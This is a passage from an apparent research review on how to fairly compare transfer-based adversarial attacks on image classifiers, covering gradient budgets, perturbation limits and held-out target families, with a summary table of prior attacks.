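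On CIFAR-10, the plain ensemble had 40 models, ten of each of four designs. Its attack success rate was 98.2%, compared with 99.9% for 40 checkpoints of one ResNet-18. All the surrogates and targets were CNNs, and rates this close to 100% are weak evidence about the effect of mixing.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to give both sides the same number of gradient computations. Otherwise, one network might do as well as several only because more gradients were computed from it. LTA computes 600 surrogate gradients per picture, and ViT-EnsembleAttack computes 240, compared with 40 for the plain ensemble. Surrogates also differ in size, so total computing time is a useful second check. The computation used to train checkpoints or tune random versions should be reported separately.

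Both sides of the comparison should attack the same images, and every target should classify those images correctly before the attack. Both sides also need the same perceptual limit, which can be a strict budget for attacks on pixels. Comparing them with an attack like LTA requires either clipping LTA's changes at the end or giving the competing attacks a larger budget. By a rough calculation, BFA would need an ε of about 27 to change images as much as LTA does.

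The targets should include families absent from both sets of surrogates. If the only targets are CNNs and ViTs, a mixed set always has a model from the target's family, whereas a single CNN is often from the other family. That helps an attacker who expects a ViT, but it doesn't show that mixing produces images that work more generally. MLP-Mixer, ResMLP and gMLP would be suitable targets, though they share some features with ViTs.

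In the following table, the last column asks whether the main tests included a family missing from every set of surrogates.

| Attack | Compared with a mixed ensemble | Equal gradients | Same enforced limit | Targets from an absent family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTA | no | no | no | yes |
| Feature permutation | no | yes, for most rivals | yes | yes |
| Self-ensemble | no | roughly | yes | yes |
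| ViT-EnsembleAttack | no | no | yes | partly |
| Checkpoints | yes | in one test | yes | no |

None of these studies meets all the conditions. Li and colleagues come closest, and a modest extension of their experiment would meet them. It would compare checkpoints of ResNet-18, checkpoints of ViT-T, and an equal mixture of the two, drawing four models per step from pools of the same size and using momentum throughout. Testing on MLP targets would then show whether the mixture still does better when the target belongs to neither family.
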